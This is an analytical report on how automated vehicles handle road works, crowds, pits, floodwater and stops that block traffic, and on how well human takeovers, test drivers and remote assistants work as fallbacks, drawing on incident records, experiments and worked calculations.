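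The method can find a path between the pair walking shoulder to shoulder with their centres 1 metre apart. In this example, h is 0.5 metres and the robot aims for the midpoint. When the planner considers each person alone, a sidestep of 0.4 metres is 61% as likely as walking straight on.

| What the two people do | Separate predictions, multiplied | Spacing factors, multiplied | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
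| Both walk straight on | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Each steps 0.4 m aside | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

Stepping aside is now about 1.7 times as likely as walking straight on, so the planner can head for a gap that does not exist yet. The table covers only the moment they meet, but the full model applies the factors at every moment along the paths.

Trautman tested this approach in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, collecting data on 488 runs. In crowds approaching one person per square metre, the most complete version, which also allowed for people changing destination, performed about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

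The method assumes that other people have noticed the robot and are willing and able to make room. Trautman rejects the stronger assumption that they will always give way, because it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous. In his model, if someone keeps walking straight, the observations gradually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes round them. A robot at walking pace has time to make this adjustment, but a car at 20 mph travels 9 metres for every second it waits for a person to move.

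The assumption of cooperation is also weakest around road works. A worker cutting asphalt with their back to the traffic has not noticed the car, and a skip cannot move out of the way. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) notes that the cooperative model should work for people who are already moving, but that other situations need more complex social behaviour. It cites a robot that used speech, movement and touch to clear its path. A car can attract attention with its horn and lights but can communicate very little else with them.

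Another option is to avoid places where the robot is likely to freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will leave a robot no way through and steers it around that zone. This reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult indoor tests. On a one-lane street there may be no way around, so the car would have to decide whether to enter the street at all.

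### Pits, wet concrete and floodwater

A pit is harder to detect than most obstacles, which stick up from the road, because most of it is out of sight until the car is close. From a sensor 2 metres above the road, with a pit 3 metres long beginning 40 metres ahead, only the top 15 centimetres of the far wall are visible, which is about one row of the example lidar's beams. Those beams land slightly further away and lower than they would on a flat road. The return would be the same whether the pit were half a metre or 3 metres deep.

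A driverless taxi from Baidu's Apollo Go service fell into a pit 3 metres deep in Chongqing in August 2025. The passenger was unhurt and climbed out by ladder. Witnesses said crews had fenced off the municipal works with barricades and warning signs, according to The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing*. It was unclear whether the car had hit the barrier. Reuters verified the location of videos of the accident but could not establish how the car got into the pit (TimesLIVE, 2025).

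The cause could therefore have been a missed barrier, a gap in the fence or a misjudged surface. Baidu said its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without an accident for which it was liable. That record is little evidence of how the cars handle pits, which they seldom encounter. Remote drivers at a Baidu base in the same district could take control of its cars, but The Standard does not report that any did.

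Wet concrete can be level with the road and much the same colour, so its shape and a quick look at its surface may not reveal the danger. In August 2023, a car with no passengers from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into a freshly poured section of Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco. Mihalascu (2023), in *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*, reports that it went only a short distance before its front wheels sank. The crew had put out cones and posted workers with flags at each end of the block, according to Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023). The car could have avoided the concrete by obeying them, even if it could not recognise the concrete itself.

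Floods usually arrive before anyone can put out cones. On 20 April 2026, the empty Waymo car described earlier slowed for floodwater but drove into it. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the water swept the car away in the San Antonio area, but dates the incident to 21 April. Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

According to NHTSA, Waymo's first remedy, made the same day, was to change its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This did not make the cars better at judging water. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, required the company to file an amended report because it had not yet supplied a final remedy. On 20 May another empty car drove onto a flooded road, and Waymo halted service in five cities, according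 to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) places this second failure in Atlanta.

Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake in the same spring. In early May, one stopped at water on a main street in Austin and blocked traffic. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through. Those drivers could judge the water's depth by watching the vehicle in front, and an ADS could do the same, though the first car to reach a flood has no vehicle to watch.

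### When stopping is the hazard

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and several Waymo cars stopped in the road. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one blocking an intersection on Oak Street and another disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo suspended service at about 11 a.m. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that the water reached three feet in places. Some of these cars may have been right to stop, because driving into water that deep could have been much worse than blocking a lane.

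A correct decision to stop can still put other people in danger. If a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and nobody can pass, a car that blocks it for ten minutes holds up 100 vehicles. At 7.5 metres each, they form a queue 750 metres long, which an ambulance may have to get through. A car stopped across the entrance to a building site can leave delivery trucks waiting in live traffic and keep an ambulance from reaching an injured worker.

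San Francisco's emergency services and transit operators have complained about this for years. In August 2023, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said it was not her firefighters' job to "babysit their vehicles" (Hetzner, 2023). Gizmodo counted 12 reported incidents between Cruise cars and the city's transit agency from September 2022 to March 2023, including one where a car stopped in front of a bus. California will introduce fines in 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026).

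The danger grows when many cars stop together, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. In a later incident in China, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stalled. According to GDN Online, a police officer said the doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside.

Pulling over first is usually better than stopping in the lane, but the car must choose where to pull over using the same perception software that got it into difficulty. The Phoenix car hit the utility pole during a pullover. In Atlanta, a passenger told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a church's flooded parking area. A planner should check the stopping place as carefully as the road. It should also stop early, while there is still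 room for others to pass, because a car that waits until it is among the obstacles may have no good place left to stop.

Keeping cars off the road avoids both the flood and the blockage. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms, and said it wanted to keep routes clear for first responders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing in advance depends on a forecast, and Waymo said the flooding in Atlanta came before the official flash flood advisory. The company did not answer when the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked what its cars would do if a burst water main flooded the road.

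## A person in the driving seat as fallback

The oldest remedy for a self-driving car that can't cope with road works is for someone inside to take the wheel. Most licensed drivers can follow a row of cones, and a person in the seat doesn't depend on a data link. Whether this works depends on whether the car gives the person as much time as they need to take over.

### From the warning to the first touch of the brake

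In a takeover, the driver has to notice the warning or the hazard, understand the scene, decide what to do, and act. At a lane closure, for example, a driver reading a phone hears a chime, looks up, works out from the cones that the lane is ending, looks for a gap in the next lane, and moves a foot to the brake. These stages can overlap, and many people brake before they have worked out what the cones mean.

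Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request or the critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, although means for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 116 km/h (72 mph), a car covers about 32 metres each second.

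| Condition | Mean takeover time | Distance at 116 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 88 m |
| High urgency, usually 8 seconds or less to a collision | 2.25 s | 73 m |
| Low urgency, with no collision in prospect or at least 15 seconds to spare | 3.95 s | 127 m |
| Holding a phone or other device | 3.61 s | 116 m |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly due to motivation, because people who are not in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their position first. A long takeover time is therefore not necessarily a bad sign.

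Comparisons within the same experiment give a better idea of what slows people down. Holding a device added about 1.3 seconds to takeover time, and a warning with sound or vibration cut it by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual one. Drivers were also about a second faster on their second takeover. An owner who meets a closure after months of uneventful driving is more like a participant taking over for the first time.

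These averages probably make takeovers look safer than they are. Only five of the studies used a real car. The averages leave out participants who never responded, and timing stops when the driver first touches a control, even if the driver then swerves into another car. Averages also hide slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator experiment with 30 people, the mean reaction time was 3.12 seconds and the standard deviation was 0.62. If the times followed a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the slow side, about 9% of takeovers would have taken more than 4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe warning time.

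### Takeovers at a simulated work zone

In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested takeovers at road works. They put 41 young adults in a real car cockpit surrounded by screens. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h in the leftmost lane of a freeway until a work zone blocked the lane. The driver then had to slow down and merge right among cars travelling at 80 km/h.

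The warning came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before the car reached the works, at distances of 111 to 278 metres. Until then, participants watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book, depending on the trial.

The drivers made 1,312 takeovers. For a later test, the researchers sampled 200 that ended in a collision, which they reported as about 57.3% of all the collisions. That implies about 349 collisions, or 27% of the takeovers. A takeover typically takes 2 or 3 seconds, which fits within even the shortest warning, so many of the drivers who crashed had probably taken control in time but then failed to slow down or find a gap. The cars beside them were only about 40 to 50 metres apart.

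The figure is not an estimate for real roads. The participants had driven for an average of only 3.6 years and knew that nobody could get hurt. But they faced a takeover about every two and a half minutes, so they expected one and had plenty of practice.

Experiments may also make drivers more alert than they would be in their own cars, because participants usually do one task that the researcher assigns. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 people in a simulator and let them choose and switch between tasks in some trials. In these trials, the median participant did not look at the traffic once in the 20 seconds before the takeover request. Participants also trusted the system more than in the other trials (78 out of 100 instead of 71) but felt less ready to take over (52 instead of 62).

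### The Xiaomi crash of 29 March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier at road works on an expressway in China's Anhui province, killing three university students. The car had been using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance function. According to CarNewsChina (2025), barriers closed the lane and diverted traffic to the opposite side of the road.

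Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. Gizmochina (2025) gives most of the entries, and Pandayoo adds the two early warnings to the driver.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance is active, with the car at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns the driver about mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The system detects an obstacle, issues a warning and begins to slow down |
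| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steers left and brakes at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right and brakes at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The warning came 2 to 4 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 60 to 120 metres from the barrier. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have travelled 88 metres before touching a control. Stopping from 116 km/h under hard braking (8 m/s²) would have taken another 65 metres, for a total of about 153 metres.

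The driver of the SU7 took control about a second after the warning, much faster than average. With full braking from the first moment, the car would have needed about 97 metres to stop, which was possible only if the true distance was near the top of the range. The driver braked only partly while also steering, and the car still had about 70% of its original kinetic energy when it hit the barrier.

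The takeover was excellent by the usual measure, takeover time. The driver had about a second to identify the obstacle and decide whether to steer round it, which makes it hard to blame them for not braking harder. The earlier warnings suggest that the driver's attention lapsed during the trip, but the last one came more than seven minutes before the obstacle alert, so they don't establish that the driver was distracted at 22:44.

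A warning 10 seconds before the barrier would have given the driver about 320 metres, more than twice what the average driver would have needed to stop. The system's late detection of the closure therefore contributed more to the danger than the driver's reaction did.

This timeline comes from the manufacturer, which had an interest in how people judged its system. Reports of its statement also differ slightly, as AFP (2025) wrote that the car handed control to the driver, while CarNewsChina wrote that the driver took it. Xiaomi gave its data to the police, and Tongling city authorities set up a special investigation team. The case was still open when Shen reported on it for the Chinese news site Jiemian shortly after the crash.

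### When the car gives no warning

In December 2022, another car using Level 2 assistance approached a temporary work zone in the leftmost lane of a straight, well-lit urban expressway. The zone had cones, signs and an engineering vehicle with its lights on. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* that this car, unlike the Xiaomi, gave its driver no warning. The driver took over about 1.5 seconds before hitting the engineering vehicle, too late to avoid it.

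Li and colleagues then drove two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers towards obstacles on a closed track. At 60 km/h, neither car recognised a traffic cone. One stopped for a stationary vehicle, but the other didn't recognise it. Neither car had lidar, so the results may not apply to cars that have it.

A driver who waits for a request would fail in all these cases, so studies that measure takeover time from a chime cover only part of the problem. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many drivers who intervene at Level 2 do so without a request. It instead times their first action relative to the moment the system disengages. This method is practical for studying interventions on real roads, but it can't show how long the driver had been able to see the hazard.

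Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds' warning of an obstacle ahead. They add the 2.72-second average takeover time from Zhang and colleagues to 1.40 seconds, the average time left before impact when their own test drivers took over from a car that had not reacted. But they had told these drivers to wait until no more than 2 seconds remained, so the 1.40 seconds reflects that instruction at least as much as what people can do. Using an average takeover time as a minimum also leaves too little time for slower drivers. At 116 km/h, a car travels 133 metres in 4.12 seconds, which is less than the average driver needs to stop.

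### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators supervised automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. She argued that better automation could make the operator's contribution more important and harder.

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. The operator's skills fade from lack of use, yet taking over in an emergency requires more skill than usual, because something is already wrong. Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing and need time to catch up. Bainbridge noted that people about to take manual control might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early for this reason.

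Watching for a rare fault is also hard. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. An alarm can detect the fault instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

A car owner who uses assistance on freeways still steers and brakes on other streets, so basic skills should fade less than a plant operator's. But the owner rarely practises taking over with a few seconds to understand a scene that the car has misread. The Xiaomi system had been active for only 17 minutes, so the problem can also arise well within half an hour.

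An invented example shows how inattention can cancel out better software. Suppose a car wrongly heads into 1 closure in 1,000 and its driver catches 95% of these errors, so the car enters 1 closure in 20,000. The manufacturer then cuts the software's error rate to 1 in 10,000, but the driver now sees errors so rarely that they catch only half. The car still enters 1 closure in 20,000.

This effect has a limit. A driver who missed 5% of errors at first can get at most 20 times worse, by missing all of them. If the software makes less than a twentieth as many errors as before, road workers are safer even if the driver stops watching altogether. The danger is greatest with systems that are good enough to make drivers inattentive but still depend on them to catch errors.

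*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists in this field tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability, when it is also an indispensable asset. This is a fair point about road works, where a driver may have to improvise around a missing sign or a badly placed cone. But improvising takes time, and the driver in the Xiaomi crash had almost none.

For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge advised making the response automatic, however expensive that is. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the system should not be built. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a failure is hard to notice when the car drifts smoothly between two cones at a steady speed.

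### Watching the driver and warning earlier

Many cars now monitor the driver, typically with a camera that checks where they are looking or sensors that detect hands on the wheel. This addresses Bainbridge's worry about attention, but the evidence for it is mixed. A driver can look at a row of cones while thinking about something else, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which eyes on the road and hands on the wheel were only weakly related to a safe takeover.

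The crash happened even though Xiaomi's system had warned the driver twice. Monitoring can still be useful. The warnings may be why the driver reacted so quickly, and automatically slowing the car after the second warning might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

A car could also monitor how well the takeover is going. Sun and colleagues built a model that uses the last half second of driving to estimate how accurately the driver is judging distances, how strongly they react to approaching objects, and how long their actions are delayed. It then simulates the next 3 seconds. In the 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, the model predicted 89.5% of the collisions at least half a second ahead and 58.5% at least 2 seconds ahead. A simpler method, which assumed that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction, predicted 22% and 15%, respectively.

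With 2 seconds' notice, the car could brake or correct the steering. But this test included only takeovers that ended in a collision, so it can't measure how often the model raises false alarms. That rate matters because a car that overrode a driver steering correctly around a worker could cause a crash.

Warning the driver earlier is more promising. Zhang and colleagues describe one review that found that less than 7 seconds of warning was not enough for a fully distracted driver, and another that found that 10 seconds appeared to be enough. More time helps because the driver can look around before acting. Some people are slow even then, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites research by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers with no emergency took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

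In the freeway closure described earlier, a car at 65 mph passes the first warning sign 54 seconds before it reaches the taper. If it requested a takeover at that sign, even a driver who needed 25.7 seconds would have 28 seconds left to merge. A person in the driving seat is therefore a good fallback when the car detects the works at the first sign or has data about them in advance, but a poor one when it doesn't detect the closure until it reaches the barrier.

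### Carrying on, warning or switching off

When a Level 2 or Level 3 system reaches road works, it can keep driving, warn the driver and keep driving, or hand over control completely. In both the Xiaomi crash and the December 2022 crash, driver assistance stayed on until the last few seconds. Keeping it on is convenient when the system can handle the road works, but it gives drivers no reason to pay more attention there than anywhere else.

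A warning given while the system keeps driving gives the driver time to look up without having to take the controls immediately. This especially suits Level 2, where the driver should already be watching. A handover leaves no doubt about who is driving, but it has to happen early. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the test cars gave a warning less than a second before they began to leave their lane on a sharp curve, and switched off lane-keeping at the same moment as the warning. A driver who had been relying on the system would have had almost no time to steer.

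International standards let manufacturers decide how much warning to give the driver. According to Li and colleagues, the standards bodies SAE and ISO call for sufficient warning but don't set a number of seconds. A number would be hard to choose, since a driver needs more time at higher speeds and in heavier traffic. Regulators could instead require a handover, or at least a clear warning, at the first road works sign the system detects. The owner would usually have to drive for only a few minutes. False alarms are a more serious drawback, because drivers who repeatedly take over for old cones on the shoulder may start to ignore the request.

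### Test drivers

A test driver is better placed to take over than an owner. Test drivers have to watch the road throughout, can learn from the manufacturer which situations the software handles badly, and take over more often. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, expectation shortened takeover times by about half a second and practice by about one second. After California's ban, Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists at the wheel. These advantages make that much safer than driverless testing.

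There is little direct evidence of how many errors such drivers catch. When the car gave a warning but failed to stop, two experienced drivers on Li and colleagues' track took over within about 0.5 to 1.8 seconds of the warning. They also avoided a collision when the car did not detect an obstacle at all. But there were only two drivers, and they knew an obstacle was coming. Waymo's collision with a fallen utility line in Atlanta, described earlier, shows that a test driver on a public road can also miss a hazard.

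Test drivers also have to decide how long to let the car continue. If they step in too soon, they learn less about the software. The drivers on the track intervened with an average of 1.40 seconds left, which is 23 metres at 60 km/h. At 65 mph, the same time covers 41 metres, but stopping takes about 53 metres even with hard braking. On a freeway, a driver who waited that long would have to swerve, possibly towards workers or other traffic. A company that tests near closures should therefore tell its drivers to intervene as soon as the car fails to begin merging at the expected point.

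Bainbridge's problem returns as the software improves and errors become rarer. If a car wrongly enters 1 closure in 10,000 and passes 50 closures in a shift, its test driver will see an error about once every 200 shifts. Nobody could stay fully alert for that long just by being told to.

Staging errors on a closed track, without telling test drivers when to expect one, could keep them alert and measure how many errors they catch. Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing a system's failures because operators would stop trusting it. That is a good reason not to stage errors for owners, who might switch off a system that usually helps them, but some distrust of the software is useful in a test driver.

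## Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote assistant can help dozens of cars in turn, whereas a test driver can watch only one. In early 2026, seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. According to Waymo's letter, about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly one for every 43 cars. An assistant answers a query from one car, then returns to a pool to wait for the next.

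This arrangement is cheap, but a car gets useful help only if it asks, someone is free and the answer is right.

### One request at a coned lane

Suppose a robotaxi on a city street reaches a slanting row of cones that closes its lane. The next lane is open, but a solid line separates the two. The details differ between companies, but their letters describe roughly this sequence:

1. The ADS detects the cones but is unsure whether it may cross the line. It slows or stops and sends a request.
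2. The company's system assigns the request to a free assistant who has trained for that kind of question.
3. The assistant reads the question and looks at the view from the car's cameras. At Motional, a robotaxi company, the assistant also receives the ADS's proposed plan.
4. The assistant answers yes or no, approves the plan or suggests a different path.
5. The ADS compares the answer with what its sensors detect at that moment. It may follow the advice, delay it or reject it.
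6. The ADS steers the car into the open lane. If it finds no safe way through, the car stays where it is.

Waymo says remote assistants answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. Its cars sometimes send a request even when the automated driving system could confidently proceed, and the system resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Waymo (2024) adds that a car may still stop after receiving advice, and that a roadside crew sometimes has to retrieve it.

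The check in step 5 is better at preventing collisions than misunderstandings. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the ADS delayed following a suggested path because the sensors detected a cyclist about to enter it. But if an assistant wrongly tells a car that a coned-off lane is open, the first few hundred feet behind the cones may be empty, and the sensors may detect nothing that contradicts the answer.

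### How far a car travels during the delay

Waymo's median one-way delay between a car and a remote helper is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Someone driving the car remotely from abroad would see the road about 250 milliseconds late, and each movement of the controls would take another 250 milliseconds to reach the car.

| Speed | Distance in 250 ms (one way) | Distance in 500 ms (both ways) |
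|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | 7.3 m | 14.5 m |
| 30 mph | 3.4 m | 6.7 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |

These distances exclude the driver's reaction time. Even at 10 mph, the car travels further during the delay than the 1.7 metres it takes to stop under hard braking.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Delay matters much less in remote assistance because the ADS can brake without waiting for the assistant. But the assistant's answer can still go out of date. If a flagger turns the paddle from SLOW to STOP while the assistant is replying, the ADS has to detect the change itself.

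### What the companies allow

The letters, and the companies' later replies to Markey's staff, allow a rough comparison.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Austin, Palo Alto | Not given |
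| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or replace the ADS's plan | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |

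Tesla is the only one of the seven that reports using remote driving on public roads. Tesla's letter describes it as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew. The remote driver can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in February that it had never used this tool outside training.

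Markey's office particularly criticises Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote staff and need only a Philippine driving licence. The office argues that distance increases delay. Waymo replies that network quality matters more, though it reports an extra 100 milliseconds of delay for overseas staff. That difference is trivial when an answer takes several seconds. The concern about licences is more serious, because an assistant may have to interpret American signs, cones and school buses. Waymo says it trains these assistants in local US road rules and leaves complex emergencies to staff in the United States.

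An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, visited one of Waymo's remote centres in 2025 and, according to the company, confirmed that its practices met an industry standard for remote assistance. Waymo's letter does not include figures on how often its remote staff give wrong answers.

### Wrong guidance in Chandler

In May 2021, a Waymo van carrying a passenger got stuck among traffic cones in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo said in a statement reported by Autoblog (2021) that the van had detected an unusual situation in a long work zone and asked a remote specialist for more information. The remote team gave "incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the van to resume its route.

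According to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*, construction workers then removed the cones, but the van stayed still for a few minutes. When Waymo's roadside crew arrived, the van drove away. It stopped at more cones and drove off again as the crew approached. Eventually a crew member got into the driver's seat and finished the trip.

The wrong guidance may explain why the van got stuck, but not why it kept leaving when help arrived. In Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, Bryant Walker Smith, an autonomous vehicle researcher at the University of South Carolina, found it surprising that nobody had ordered the van to stay put. He saw poor coordination between the van, the remote staff and the crew on the ground. A van that may set off at any moment endangers anyone walking up to it. A command to hold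 position until the crew releases the van would remove that danger, even if the software got no better at interpreting cones.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a more recent error in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

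Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the assistant replied. The Waymo car had been the first vehicle to stop, and it would have stayed stopped longer, as the law required, if the assistant had not replied.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant worked in Michigan, while Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences concerns its overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter, because the bus stayed in place with its stop arms out. The assistant may have misread the picture or the question. The red lights were flashing, so a brief look could have caught them while they were dark. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

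Waymo wrote in its letter that the ADS can reject unsafe path suggestions, but in Austin the ADS accepted incorrect information about the signals. It had requested that information because it had low confidence in its own reading of them, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

It could still have treated the answer as fallible. Suppose the ADS puts the chance that the signals are active at 80%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance after a "No" is:

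(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) = 3.9%

A 3.9% chance of driving past children boarding a bus, or into a lane where people are working, is too high. In such cases the car could wait and ask a second assistant. That would roughly double the staff time for these questions, and the second assistant might misread the same images, but an unnecessary half-minute wait does little harm.

### Tesla's crashes under remote drivers

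Tesla has told NHTSA about three crashes that happened while a remote employee was moving the car, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
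| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

In January, a safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation. According to the crash narrative Tesla filed with NHTSA, the remote driver took control while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and scraped its front left side against the barricade. The car had no passengers, and Tesla reported no injuries.

A safety monitor was also present in the July crash, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel both times. The monitor could see the road directly, without the delay of a data link. Perhaps each monitor assumed that the remote driver had seen the obstacle. A company that puts two people in charge of a car has to tell them which one is responsible for braking.

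The reports don't establish why the remote drivers hit these things. Electrek mentions delay, a limited view and the lack of physical feel for the car. At 9 mph, the car would travel about 2 metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, enough to matter beside a barricade. A gap in the camera view near the front left corner could also have led to a collision.

Both Austin crashes happened at close to Tesla's current limit of 10 mph. A car at 9 mph has 20 times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph, so a lower limit would make such collisions much milder. But the car would block the road for longer, because it takes 30 seconds to cover 27 metres at 2 mph, compared with about 7 seconds at 9 mph.

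Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff drive cars remotely, so the crash rate for these interventions is unknown. Electrek notes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but those reports leave out interventions that ended safely. Three minor crashes in 30 interventions would be alarming, while three in 30,000 might be acceptable in exchange for clearing roads quickly.

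### How often remote help works

Successful remote help seldom leaves a public record, because a car that gets past some cones and drives on generates no crash report. One documented case of useful help came after a Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police.

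Motional reported in its letter that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary objects. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional credits to better lane changing and avoidance. The company also uses paths that its staff have reviewed as training data, which can reduce later requests for help. However, the falling share doesn't prove that the number of these sessions fell. If they stayed at 90 a day while all others rose from 10 to 1,410, the share would also drop from 90% to 6%. Motional reports no crash or near miss that remote help contributed to.

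All seven companies refused to publish how often their staff help. Markey's office suggests that the cars may rely heavily on people, but Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, while the fleet completes about 400,000 trips and 4 million miles. Even if the assistants were always busy, they could give each trip only about 1.8 minutes on average, or 11 seconds per mile, so the ADS must do nearly all of the driving without help.

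Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software. That is reasonable, since some requests are only about whether a passenger has left the car dirty. But the company could publish how many answers changed a car's path, and how many of those were wrong. With both numbers for work zones, outsiders could start to judge whether the assistants prevent more errors there than they cause.

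### When every car asks at once

Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they send 25 requests a minute, which keeps 12.5 assistants busy on average. If the requests are independent, more than 25 assistants would be busy less than 0.1% of the time. A company with 70 assistants on duty would have more than enough.

A storm or a power cut could make all the cars send requests ten times as often. Then 250 requests would arrive each minute, but 70 assistants could answer only 140, so the backlog would initially grow by 110 a minute.

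The backlog doesn't grow forever if cars stop while they wait, because a waiting car sends no new requests. At ten times the usual rate, each moving car asks once every 12 minutes. The queue settles when the number of moving cars, M, sends exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer:

M / 12 = 140, so M = 1,680

The other 1,320 cars, or 44% of the fleet, are waiting in the street. The same calculation gives the results for other rates.

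| Rate of requests | Cars waiting at any moment | Average wait, including the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | About 12 | 30 seconds |
| 5 times usual | About 60 | 30 seconds |
| 6 times usual | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 times usual | 1,320 | 9 minutes |
| 20 times usual | 2,160 | 15 minutes |

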